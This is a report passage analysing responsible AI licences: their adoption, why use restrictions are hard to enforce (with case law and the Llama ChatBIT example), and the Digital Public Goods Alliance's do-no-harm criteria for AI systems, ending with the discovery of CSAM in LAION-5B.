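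Contractor and colleagues expect most enforcement to happen outside court. Companies have lawyers review the licences of the software they use, so they would avoid forbidden uses to escape expensive litigation. This is plausible for a hospital or a bank, and the letters Crockford received from lawyers about "Good, not Evil" suggest that even a vague clause can worry careful companies. It is less plausible for an anonymous scammer, who has no legal department. Contractor and colleagues also admit that an independent developer would struggle to enforce a licence against a large corporation. They add that unenforced licences could become another form of "ethics washing", the appearance of ethical conduct without the substance.

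By 2024 the licences had multiplied and were causing confusion. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences and grouped them into 22 types. Nearly all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some had rules on health care or military use. A developer who combines components under different licences will probably have to follow the stricter set of restrictions.

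McDuff and colleagues propose "standardized customization", in which developers would start from a common set of restrictions and use an online generator to add others by subject, such as privacy or health. A second tool would scan a project's components and report which restrictions apply. One of the four developers they interviewed said licensing was "not our expertise", which supports the case for ready-made clauses. Standard wording would make restrictions easier to compare, but they could still be vague.

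### Adoption up to January 2024

The licences spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues counted them on Hugging Face, among the model pages that stated a licence:

| Date | Pages with a RAIL | Share of pages with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

In the last count, RAILs were second to Apache 2.0, which had 38%. McDuff and colleagues counted Llama 2's licence separately, and it covered another 3,566 pages. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, however, because some of the most popular models did not use them.

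The growth is also weaker evidence of developers' preferences than it seems. Text-to-image models were the most common type with such a licence, largely because the image generator Stable Diffusion had adopted one. Anyone who published a modified Stable Diffusion had to pass on its restrictions, so many of the 41,700 pages probably reflect a single decision by Stable Diffusion's developer.

### Licences in 2025 and 2026

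Several prominent developers have since dropped use restrictions or released models without them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, attached a RAIL-style list of forbidden uses to its V3 model in December 2024. A month later, it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, an open source licence with no such list. Later in 2025, Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, and OpenAI used the same licence for its gpt-oss models.

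Google made the same change in April 2026, when its *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0. By then, people had downloaded earlier Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google's reasons were autonomy, control and clarity. Developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", which is close to the old complaint that use restrictions leave people unsure what they may do. The older Gemma models remain under the old terms.

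Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has instead made its licence more restrictive, though apparently for commercial reasons. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces the change. In July 2025 the company released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence, whose only added requirement was that very large commercial products display the model's name. The July 2026 licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to AI models to sign a separate agreement if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, citing Reuters, reported that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services.

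Meta has also kept commercial conditions. In October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open under its own licence, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as having "limited commercial terms". RedMonk's survey confirms that there has been no uniform move to permissive licences. However, a restrictive licence is not necessarily a safety measure, as Kimi K3's revenue clause shows.

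Both companies also describe safety measures built into the models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of K3's successor. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public, and checked the model against the company's own thresholds for severe risks. Moonshot's measure will probably last longer than Meta's, because anyone who wants to teach a model what it never learned has to supply the missing material.

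## What happens when use restrictions are broken

To stop a forbidden use, a developer must have a legal right that the user has infringed, learn of the breach, identify someone to sue and obtain an order that would help. Use restrictions are hard to enforce at each of these steps, though not always for the same reason.

### Do developers have a right to enforce?

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, give the most detailed sceptical answer in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They doubt that US copyright covers model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office registers work made with AI only if a person had "creative control" over it. The Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar,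 because developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of weights. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

Developers could reply that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from a program somebody wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. Developers could also describe the weights as a compilation of the training data. But most developers took that data from the web and do not own it, and a company fighting lawsuits over the data would not want to tell a court that its model contains copies. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the weights, but users can easily switch to other software. All this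 is a prediction about how US courts would rule, though Henderson and Lemley cite scholars with similar doubts about Canadian and EU law.

If copyright does cover weights, much depends on the wording of the licence. The leading case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, decided in 2008 by the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court. Jacobsen had published software under an open source licence, the Artistic License. Katzer copied and modified some of the files for a commercial product. According to Stanford CIS (2008), he failed to describe his changes or include the licensing information. The lower court thought this was at most a breach of contract, because the licence was "intentionally broad".

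The appeals court disagreed. The Artistic License grants its rights "provided that" the user meets certain conditions, and Filewrapper, a legal blog, explains that California contract law treats those words as conditional. A user who fails a condition has no permission to copy, so the copies infringe copyright. If a user instead breaks a promise, which lawyers call a covenant, the permission survives and the owner can sue only for breach of contract. ARE Law's *Copying Of Open Source Software In Violation Of Artistic Licence* adds that without a copyright claim, the court could not have presumed that the breach caused irreparable harm, a presumption that would have helped Jacobsen get an injunction.

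By this test, BigCode's licence is stronger than BLOOM's, because it makes compliance with the restrictions a condition of the grant. But the conditions Katzer broke governed how he passed on the code, and a ban on medical advice has little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley cite a later decision, *MDY v. Blizzard*, in which another appeals court looked for a link between the condition and the rights copyright gives the owner. A court could therefore enforce a duty to include the licence with every copy and still treat the ban on medical advice as a promise rather than a condition.

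Developers without a copyright claim have to rely on contract. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept the terms, and US courts usually count this as agreement. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley observe that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. If a university publishes a retrained model without the original restrictions, the developer may have a claim against the university, but probably not against a company that downloads the university's version.

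Copyright law can also block a contract claim. In the United States it overrides state-law claims that assert rights equivalent to copyright, even over material that copyright doesn't protect. Courts disagree about how broadly this applies. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit said that simple contracts are almost never affected. The Second Circuit, however, rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. In May 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against X Corp. in a similar dispute over posts copied from its platform, saying that the company was trying to create its own private copyright system.

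Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training rival models to fare worst under these decisions. Responsible-use clauses have better prospects because a ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy rather than control over copies. The clauses least related to copying are the easiest to defend as contract terms, but a contract does not carry over when one user passes the model to another. These clauses are also the hardest to defend as copyright conditions.

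### Finding out about a breach

In January 2024 OpenAI banned the account of a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. Developers of open-weight models have no accounts to watch or close, but outsiders can see whether people who build on a model pass on its restrictions.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub, the main website for sharing software code. They collected records of about 1.6 million models up to April 2025 and selected the 9,112 that had more than 20 "likes". They then searched GitHub for files of Python code that named any of these models. To exclude files that only mentioned a model in a comment, they analysed the code's structure to find commands that run a model. This left 136,375 software projects that used 6,999 models.

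Finally, they compared each model's licence with the licences in the project. In 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project, the project's licence was incompatible with the model's. In 109,214 links, about 30% of the total, the model had a machine-learning licence, the category that includes use restrictions, and the project had a permissive licence such as MIT. The table shows how often projects kept the model's type of licence.

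| Type of licence on the model | Links where the project kept that type |
|---|---|
| Permissive, such as MIT or Apache 2.0 | 91.9% |
| Strong copyleft | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike, a weaker form of copyleft | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning licences | 0.4% |

These figures show that hardly any projects carry the restrictions forward in their own licences, but not that 35.5% of projects broke the law. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must include the terms of a machine-learning licence even if its own code has a different licence. But some projects contain no copy of the model, only a line of code that downloads it from Hugging Face, where users can read the original licence. The owner of such a project could argue that they never distributed the model and so did not have to pass on its licence terms.

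The result also depends heavily on the rules for comparing licences. Under two existing sets of rules, one from an earlier study and one from the European Commission, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same links had conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues reply that these rules were designed for ordinary software and don't cover the special terms of AI licences. That is a good reason to prefer the new rules, but the high figure then depends largely on one reading of the duty to pass restrictions on.

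The study also did not examine what the applications do. A photo-sorting project may omit a ban on surveillance from its licence without spying on anyone. Projects could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence, which suggests carelessness more than defiance.

Restrictions also disappear when people publish modified models on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of models with those of their descendants. When a descendant of a model under Google's Gemma terms had a different licence, that licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. The study attributes this to market and social pressure towards openness outweighing the fear of legal enforcement.

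### Llama and the Chinese military researchers

One prominent breach became known through a paper written by the people involved. In June 2024, six researchers from three Chinese institutions described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. Reuters reported on the paper on 1 November 2024.

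According to the Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024), the researchers started from Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model, and added their own parameters. They wanted a tool that could gather and process intelligence and provide reliable information for operational decisions. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls the model Llama-13B and reports that they trained it further on 100,000 items of military conversation. According to the same article, the paper did not specify exactly how anyone would use the chatbot.

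Meta responded that using Llama for military purposes was against its terms. Mobile World Live reported that the company also denied that the chatbot had military applications. The Decoder noted that Meta has limited control over what people do with its open models.

This breach was unusually easy to detect and trace because it was public and the institutions were known, but it was hard to remedy. Even with a clear right to end the licence and demand deletion, which Meta has under its Llama 4 terms, an American company has little hope of enforcing this against a foreign army's researchers. Nobody outside the institutions could confirm that they had deleted every copy. In July 2025 RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcement of Llama's military ban as a challenge.

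Sexual deepfakes look like a more promising test. Almost all licences for the image generator Stable Diffusion contain terms that would forbid making intimate images of people without their consent, and many people have used the model to do so. Yet Henderson and Lemley found no lawsuit by a developer against any of them. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images. The suit relied on a California statute about unfair business practices and did not depend on the models' licences. It also showed that misusers are not always anonymous, since customers have to be able to find people who sell a service to the public.

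By the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use term, even where there was clear evidence of misuse. The expense of lawsuits may not be the only reason, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers also avoid suing because either outcome could hurt them. AI companies train their models on material from websites whose terms often forbid it, so if they persuaded a court to enforce terms of use strictly, website owners could cite the decision against them. If they lost, they would have weakened the terms they rely on to keep competitors away from their own data.

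It is also unclear what a developer would win by suing. A company that gave its model away has lost no sale when someone uses it for fraud, so it would struggle to prove damages. The fraud's victims have suffered the loss, but they are not parties to the licence. An injunction might stop a company with a public product, but it would do little to stop someone who can run another copy under another name.

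### Why copyleft has a better record

People do enforce some open licences. *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Welte, a programmer who helped lead work on the firewall code in the Linux operating system, received the award in November 2026 for 30 years of free software work and licence enforcement. He enforced the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence. It requires companies that distribute a program released under it to give recipients the source code, the version that programmers can read and change.

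A current case in California could let many more people enforce the GPL. In 2018 the Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio television and found GPL-licensed software in it, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The charity asked for the source code, considered Vizio's answers inadequate and sued in 2021. PPC Land counts six failed attempts by Vizio to supply the code. The Conservancy is suing as a customer, not as an author of the software. It argues that the GPL is a contract between the authors and Vizio, and that buyers of the television can enforce it because the duty to supply source code exists for their benefit.

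Vizio replied that copyright law overrides this claim and that the GPL gives no rights to third parties. A federal court has already rejected the copyright argument. In December 2023 a state judge refused to decide the case in Vizio's favour on either ground, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy's case page. This is also mildly encouraging for use restrictions, because it suggests that copyright law does not override every contract claim based on a public licence.

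DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, cites a later order that granted Vizio's motion on a narrower question about what it must give customers. Heise's *TV Software* explains that buyers cannot install modified software on these televisions without Vizio's digital keys, and criticises the ruling for leaving buyers unable to check that the published code matches the code on the device. The Software Freedom Conservancy warned that companies would claim the ruling meant more than it did. The court postponed a trial planned for January 2026 because another case had overrun. In June Torque News reported new dates of 10 to 19 August 2026.

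Whatever the outcome, the Vizio case shows why copyleft is easier to enforce than use restrictions. Programmers wrote the software, so copyright clearly covers it. The Conservancy could detect the breach by buying a television and examining it, and Vizio is a company that is easy to locate. A court can order Vizio to publish the source code, which would give users what they should have received. Someone who uses a downloaded model to write threatening messages leaves far less evidence, and an order to stop does not undo the harm.

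Copyleft also has motivated enforcers, because programmers and charities want the source code and are willing to spend years pursuing it. A model developer gains much less from preventing a stranger's misuse.

A woman who appears in a sexual deepfake might be able to use the customer's argument in the Vizio case. She could claim that the model's licence forbids such images for the benefit of people like her, and that she should be able to enforce it. She would have a stronger motive to sue than the developer. But she would be in a weaker position than a buyer of a television, who received the software and wants something that the GPL requires the seller to provide. She would also have to show that the person who made the image had agreed to the licence, which is difficult if he used a copy that came without one.

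The lessons of copyleft apply better to other duties in a responsible AI licence. Katzer broke a licence that required him to describe his changes and include licensing information, and BLOOM's licence requires much the same of people who share modified models. Outsiders can check compliance, and a court can order a company to add a missing notice. If copyright covers weights, a developer could probably enforce these duties more easily than a ban on medical advice.

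### Clauses that nobody enforces

Supporters of use restrictions, such as Contractor et al. and Muñoz Ferrandis, expect them to work mostly outside court. Henderson and Lemley partly agree, accepting that developers can use terms to signal what they disapprove of and that corporate users may comply to avoid a long lawsuit. They also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel obliged to keep contracts that the law would not enforce.

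AI researchers often take such terms seriously. A prominent researcher reportedly left Google because he believed it had trained a model on ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI's terms forbid using those outputs to develop competing models. Google denied doing so, and he soon returned. The story suggests that a term can influence people without a court case, although this one protected OpenAI's business and not the public.

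However, if the restrictions had become a strong norm among programmers, more than 0.4% of the links in the GitHub study would probably have kept them. Developers also do not always build their own rules into their products. Henderson and Lemley report that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice although the developers' terms restricted such advice. This evidence does not measure how many harmful uses the clauses have prevented, but it makes it hard to assume that the number is large.

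Enforcement is more practical through websites that host models, because they can remove a model under their own rules without waiting for a court to decide whether copyright covers weights. A licence can help them explain the removal. But Meta had little success when it sent GitHub copyright notices in March 2023 asking it to remove unofficial copies of the first Llama. It eventually gave up because the model had spread across the internet and people had begun to contest the notices. Those notices concerned unauthorised copying, which a host can see on its own pages. A host would find it much harder to establish that someone had used a model for fraud on a private computer.

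Unenforced clauses also have drawbacks. Meta's ban on removing safety measures, which was already in the terms for Llama 3.2, makes no exception for good-faith research. It may therefore deter careful researchers, who were the least likely to cause harm, while criminals ignore it.

Officials can also take too much reassurance from the clauses. In 2024 a US government agency asked whether open models could reduce equity in systems that affect people's rights and safety, such as those in health care and criminal justice. Meta answered in part that its Llama 2 policy "prohibits specific high risk use cases". California went further and wrote licence terms into its AI Transparency Act. Developers must require licensees to keep the function that marks content as AI-generated, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. Henderson and Lemley expect this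 to achieve little if developers cannot enforce their licences. But the Act also orders licensees to stop using the system once the developer revokes the licence, and this duty need not depend on copyright in the weights.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, after public debate, instead of leaving the choice to companies. They acknowledge as a drawback that the US constitution prevents the government from banning some hate speech that a private licence could forbid. A certifier can check within minutes that a licence forbids fraud or surveillance, but if it gives credit for the clause, it should not tell hospitals or ministries that the clause will stop anyone determined to ignore it.

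## The "do no harm" test for digital public goods

To earn the DPG label for a model, a developer must let anyone use it for any purpose, so the DPGA does not accept responsible AI licences. The developer must also explain how the model's design guards against harm.

### The nine indicators

A product must meet all nine indicators of the DPG Standard:

1. It helps to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending hunger.
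2. It has an approved open licence.
3. Its documents make clear who owns it.
4. It does not depend on closed components, unless users can replace them with open ones.
5. Its documentation explains what it does and how to use it.
6. Users can export its non-personal data in a non-proprietary format.
7. It complies with privacy law and other applicable laws.
8. It follows relevant standards and best practices.
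9. It does no harm by design.

Indicators 7 and 9 contain most of the safety requirements. As quoted by Stinckwich and colleagues in 2026, they say a product's design must "comply with privacy and other applicable laws" and must "anticipate, prevent, and do no harm by design". Both phrases were already in the 2021 version from the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA). Since then, the DPGA has changed the indicators less than the evidence it asks for.

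The standard grew out of a list of 51 indicators that the Digital Public Goods Alliance used to review projects for teaching young children to read. That may explain why indicator 9 concentrated on the dangers of websites and apps. In 2021 its three parts required products that handled personal data to protect it, products that held content to have procedures for removing illegal material, and products that connected users to protect them from harassment, with extra care for children.

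Each of the three parts applied only to products with the feature it covered. A face-recognition model that stored no images, hosted no content and connected no users would have fallen outside all three, even though a police force could use it to identify protesters. Only the general sentence about doing no harm would have covered it, and that sentence did not specify what the developer should test.

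In September 2025 the DPGA added six privacy requirements to indicator 7. *DPGA Launches Strengthened Privacy and Data Security Framework for Digital Public Goods* (Taneja, 2025) sets out the five questions that applicants must now answer about personal data. Any developer can claim that a product collects only the minimum data it needs, but a false answer about how it deletes personal data is harder to give, because reviewers can look for the deletion tool in the open code. The DPGA recommends fuller documents, such as a data protection impact assessment, but does not require them.

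These questions suit databases better than AI models. A clinic can delete a patient's record from a database, but a record that a model has memorised remains in every copy of the weights.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) reviewed applications in three stages and displayed the applicants' documents on GitHub, under the procedure in its *DPG Standard* (2021). The DPGA reassesses products every year and archives those that are no longer active or whose developers do not supply the information it needs. An archived product can return once its developer provides the missing information. The DPGA also uses the yearly review to apply new rules to existing products, and it is asking their developers the 2025 privacy questions as each product comes up for renewal.

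The Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) reviews only the core design of a digital public good (DPG), never a local installation, which leaves a large gap. For example, MOSIP, an open platform for national identity systems, is a DPG. According to the DPGA, five live national systems built on it hold about 168 million registrations. The DPGA's review covers MOSIP's design but not whether a government using it turns people without an ID away from clinics.

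### Why an expert group rejected responsible AI licences

The DPGA and UNICEF began to adapt the standard to AI in 2023 by convening a group of more than 50 experts. Gimpel reports in *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that the experts did not agree on everything. In August 2024, the group sent non-binding recommendations to the DPG Standard Council, which maintains the standard.

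The group concluded that responsible AI licences were the wrong tool for preventing harm because they were so hard to enforce. It had seriously considered accepting them, since a licence that forbids harmful uses seems to fit a standard that demands "do no harm". Some members objected that use restrictions contradict the freedom to use open work for any purpose. Others feared that developers would feel falsely secure after attaching a list of forbidden uses and would skip the work of making the model safer.

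The absence of known lawsuits over responsible-use terms supports the group's argument about enforcement. The worry about false security is more speculative, because Gimpel gives no example of a developer who skipped safety work because of a licence, although one person Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed had the same fear. Meta, at least, presented a licence term as protection when it answered the US government about its Llama 2 policy.

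Poor enforcement alone would not justify excluding these licences, because the DPGA could have accepted them as an optional extra and required the same tests and documents from every developer. The objection about freedom rules out this combination, since even an unenforced clause makes careful users ask whether they may use the model.

The group had members on both sides of that question. Two came from the OSI, and another, Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, is more sympathetic to such licences. Opinion outside the group is also divided. Stinckwich and colleagues found support for the licences among civil-society organisations and in several developing countries, and would keep the licences to complement stronger oversight.

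### What the group proposed and what the DPGA adopted

Instead of licence restrictions, the group proposed that developers test their models, reduce any harms they found and document the results. The DPGA opened its registry to AI systems in May 2025. Its rules for these systems, which Mirón Torres (2025) set out for the DPGA's secretariat in *AI systems as digital public goods*, differ from the group's proposals in several ways.

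| Subject | Expert group, August 2024 | DPGA rules, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publish as much as possible; for the rest, offer a sample, synthetic data or controlled access | Publish all data used for training, validation and testing under an open licence |
| Code and weights | Meet the OSI's definition of open source AI | OSI-approved licences for the code and architecture, and open source terms for the weights |
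| Testing | Evidence of tests for bias, fairness, security, resilience, transparency and accountability | Information on tests for bias, fairness, transparency and security |
| Risk assessment | Mandatory for the model's intended uses | Information under five headings; fuller assessments encouraged |
| Responsible-use guide | Mandatory | No separate guide, but the documentation must cover intended uses, out-of-scope uses and known weaknesses |
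| Safety-by-design plan | Mandatory | No separate plan, but developers must describe risks and mitigations |
| Carbon footprint of training | Mandatory estimate | Not among the published requirements |
| Format of documents | Templates from the DPGA | Any format with the minimum content |

The DPGA made the rules stricter on openness and looser on safety than the group had proposed. The group would have let a developer withhold some training data if others had enough information to replicate the system. The DPGA requires all the training data, which Mirón Torres acknowledges is "a high bar". It also made three of the group's four proposed mandatory documents parts of a more general description, and dropped the carbon estimate.

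Dropping the carbon estimate did little damage. Gimpel notes that the estimate depends heavily on where a developer trains the model. A small team in a country that burns coal could report a larger footprint than a company training a bigger model on hydroelectric power. Older hardware also uses more energy, so the requirement could have made poorer developers look careless.

The missing templates matter more, because the group wanted them partly so that people could compare applications. If one developer reports error rates for each age group and another writes only that its tests found no serious bias, a ministry cannot tell which model is fairer. The DPGA chose flexibility, which spares developers from rewriting existing documents.

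The group had tried to keep the burden on small teams low, and completing the five headings takes less work than a full risk assessment. Developers still have to run some tests to answer honestly, but unlike in a full assessment, they decide how thorough those tests are.

### What developers must explain

Suppose a university trains a speech-recognition model for a minority language and wants a public health hotline to use it to transcribe calls. Volunteers recorded the training sentences and agreed to have them published, so the university can meet the open-data rule. It would then have to provide information under each of the five headings.

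| Heading | What the DPGA asks about | What the university might report |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Effects on people, especially vulnerable groups, and consultation with them | It asked older speakers and rural clinics what could go wrong |
| Bias and fairness | Steps to find and reduce bias | Error rates for each dialect and age group |
| Risks and harms | Validation tests, misuse and guardrails | The model may mishear a dosage, or someone may use it to monitor private calls |
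| Mitigations | Accuracy, robustness, security and human oversight | Tests on noisy phone lines, and advice that an operator confirm every transcript |
| Transparency | How the model reaches its results and what users learn about it | A recorded message that tells callers a machine is transcribing |

The university might discover through this exercise that its volunteers were mostly students and that the model often misunderstands older callers. It could then record more speakers before applying.

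However, the published requirements set no maximum error rate and do not list harms that would disqualify a model. If the university reported that the model made twice as many mistakes with older callers and added a warning to the model card, it would have disclosed a bias and a mitigation. The DPGA asks whether mitigations were "appropriate", but the rules do not define the word, so one reviewer might accept the warning while another might ask for more recordings.

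The test is therefore mainly a duty to investigate and disclose. It does fairly well on the four tests for a meaningful criterion when applied to ordinary failures. Misheard dosages are a real harm, and outsiders can repeat the university's tests because the data, code and weights are open. A candidate can fail by ignoring a heading, although it is unclear how bad an answer has to be. The information is less useful once somebody retrains the model, because the reported error rates describe only the original version.

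The test offers little protection against misuse. The university has to consider whether someone might use the model to monitor private calls, but a security agency can download it whatever the university writes. The DPGA also cannot protect callers if the hotline dismisses its operators to save money, which would remove the most important safeguard in the application. The model would keep its label because the DPGA does not review installations.

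### Three recognised systems or none?

The Digital Public Goods Alliance listed three AI systems in July 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues, which had put the number at zero a month earlier.

The study's summary instead says that "very few" AI systems meet the standard, and the Asian Development Bank's *ADB, UN Partners Release New Research on AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) uses the same words. The main text gives the figure of zero for 2025, when a handful of submissions were close to compliance. The foreword probably repeated the 2025 figure after it was out of date. If so, the DPGA approved its first AI systems more than half a year after it began to accept applications.

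Stinckwich and colleagues report that in late 2025 a few AI submissions were under tentative review, held up by questions about open training data and evidence on harm. This suggests that the harm test has some force, since reviewers did not just accept what developers had written. But neither the delays nor the number of listings shows whether the questions led anyone to make a safer model. Better evidence would be what the three developers wrote under the five headings and any changes they made after the DPGA sent questions back.

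The small number is also weak evidence on whether the rules are too strict. Stinckwich and colleagues think it may be a sign that the requirement to open all data and weights does not suit most public-interest systems. That is plausible, but the registry had been open to AI for only about a year, and some developers may not have known about it or wanted the label. Across all categories, the Digital Public Goods Alliance certified 46 new DPGs in 2025. It also reports 234 applications "submitted this year", without naming the year. Most applications may therefore fail or stall, but a missing licence could stop a product as easily as a weak answer about harm.

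### The UN University study

The Asian Development Bank, a member of the DPGA, commissioned the study to find out what would make an AI system a credible DPG. Stinckwich and colleagues began with an expert workshop and a review of research and policy. They then interviewed 20 specialists from governments, companies, universities and civil society in richer and poorer countries, and surveyed 37 people to see whether the themes from the interviews held more widely.

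Nine interviewees wanted a separate definition for AI systems as digital public goods, four opposed one, and seven preferred to add AI criteria to the existing definition. Survey respondents rated free access without third-party interference highest, at an average of 4.70 out of 5. They rated being free of charge lowest, at 4.03, though it mattered more to respondents from countries less prepared for AI.

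Survey respondents who rated being open source highly tended to rate public benefit lower. Stinckwich and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between maximum openness and safe, beneficial results. But the sample of 37 is small, and the correlation concerns what respondents value, not whether open systems cause more harm or do less good. Privacy and responsible AI were linked to both openness and public benefit, which suggests that people with different priorities might agree on those requirements.

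The study's strongest criticisms come from comparing two documents by the DPGA's expert group. In a 2023 discussion paper, the group preferred public verification to developers' own declarations. Its final recommendations asked applicants for more evidence but did not provide for independent verification. Stinckwich and colleagues conclude that the "credibility problem of self-reporting" remains unresolved.

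They make a similar criticism about harm after release. The group rejected responsible AI licences as a way to govern later uses but did not propose an alternative. Nobody would have to monitor released models for harm, and it would remain unclear who was responsible for a model once someone had adapted it. Several interviewees warned that malicious users can remove a model's guardrails. Another worried that systems that work well at first could become less reliable as new data come in. A review of the original design would miss both problems.

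Stinckwich and colleagues want the standard to use the Model Openness Framework, add an annex on public value and risk, create a route for data that a developer cannot publish, and require evidence that a system is ready for public services. They also call for ways to obtain redress and for "responsibility maps" showing who is accountable at each stage from the training data to the final service. In the hotline example, a caller who received the wrong dosage could use such a map to find out whether to complain to the university, the hotline or the ministry.

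### The DPGA's reply

Gimpel and Mirón Torres replied for the DPGA in June 2026, welcoming the study but rejecting its main proposal on openness. They treat openness as a pass-or-fail threshold. The DPGA also uses the Model Openness Framework but requires its most demanding class.

The disagreement is partly about how open a system must be to qualify. A registry has to accept or reject each applicant, so it would need a minimum standard even if it described each system's openness in detail. Stinckwich and colleagues would accept some systems whose data are available only under controlled access. Gimpel and Mirón Torres reply that open data help keep the do-no-harm requirement meaningful, and that a more permissive rule would gradually weaken the standard. They would rather develop better ways of governing sensitive data first.

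This caution has a drawback for safety. If a model that detects tuberculosis is trained on hospital records that only approved researchers may inspect, it cannot earn the label. The DPGA will therefore never assess how the developer tested for bias or what happens when the model misses a case. The developer can still publish the weights, and hospitals can still use them. The stricter the DPGA is about data, the fewer such models it assesses for harm, even though mistakes in medicine can be especially serious.

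Gimpel and Mirón Torres say the standard already contains most of what the study requests on evidence of risk. They are right about several items, since developers must already document a model's intended uses, known limits and the origin of its data. But the study also calls for minimum safeguards and tests in the setting where people will use the system. For these, Gimpel and Mirón Torres rely partly on a risk assessment that the DPGA recommends but does not require. A developer could meet the present rules without testing the speech model on any real calls to the hotline.

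Gimpel and Mirón Torres regard responsibility maps as a task for the wider community, including funders and governments. The DPGA cannot hold a university responsible for the decisions of a hotline the university does not control. But it could ask the university to describe its own part, for example by naming who receives reports of faults and which problems it will investigate. Users would still be free to do as they like with the model, and a hotline would know where to report that older callers were getting the wrong advice.

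### The 2026 review and the AI collection

In March the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) announced a review of the open-data requirement for the second half of the year. It suggested that small, single-task models might meet the requirement more easily than large ones. This is likely because their developers need less data and can more easily trace its source. By 18 November the DPGA had not announced a result on its blog. Kazakhstan, which joined the DPGA that month, plans to test ways of developing and sharing AI-based DPGs with the UN University and the Asian Development Bank, using examples from its own government.

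While the review was pending, the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) also promoted safer AI by launching the *DPGs for AI Collection*, a set of DPGs that help people build or test AI systems. It launched the collection on 29 October 2026 with three partners: the UN's computing centre, the Open Data Institute and the research group Digital Futures Lab. The collection began with data infrastructure, language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models.

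To join the collection, a product must be a DPG and meet further criteria. The partners look for usefulness where money and computing power are scarce, documented impact in practice, and good practice in safety by design. This lets them ask for more than the standard does without taking the DPG label away from any product. The evidence of impact also gives them some information about what happens after release, which the ordinary review leaves out. But the tuberculosis model cannot join, because a product that fails the open-data rule cannot become a DPG.

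AI can also enter the registry when developers add it to software already listed. In October 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance published a case study of the Community Health Toolkit, a DPG for frontline health workers. Its developers are adding AI while trying to keep those workers in control. Indicator 4 limits closed components only if the product cannot run without them. As worded, it seems to let a recognised health app offer an optional assistant running on a company's closed model, while the developer of an open-weight model trained on confidential records could not apply.

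## Safety criteria a certifier could test

A certifier can require developers to publish information, to carry out safety work, or to show that a model stays within a measured limit. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, the certifier might require open training data (a disclosure criterion), a bias test (a process criterion), or a limit on the share of wrong dosages (a result criterion). The DPGA's published rules for AI systems contain disclosure and process criteria but no measured limits.

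### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B shows how open training data can lead to a safety repair. It was a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. The non-profit LAION compiled it for research, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began to examine it after a tip. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had looked at keywords in a public dataset and suspected that it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

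In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched a LAION dataset mainly with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so researchers can find matches without looking at the pictures. The search found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023.

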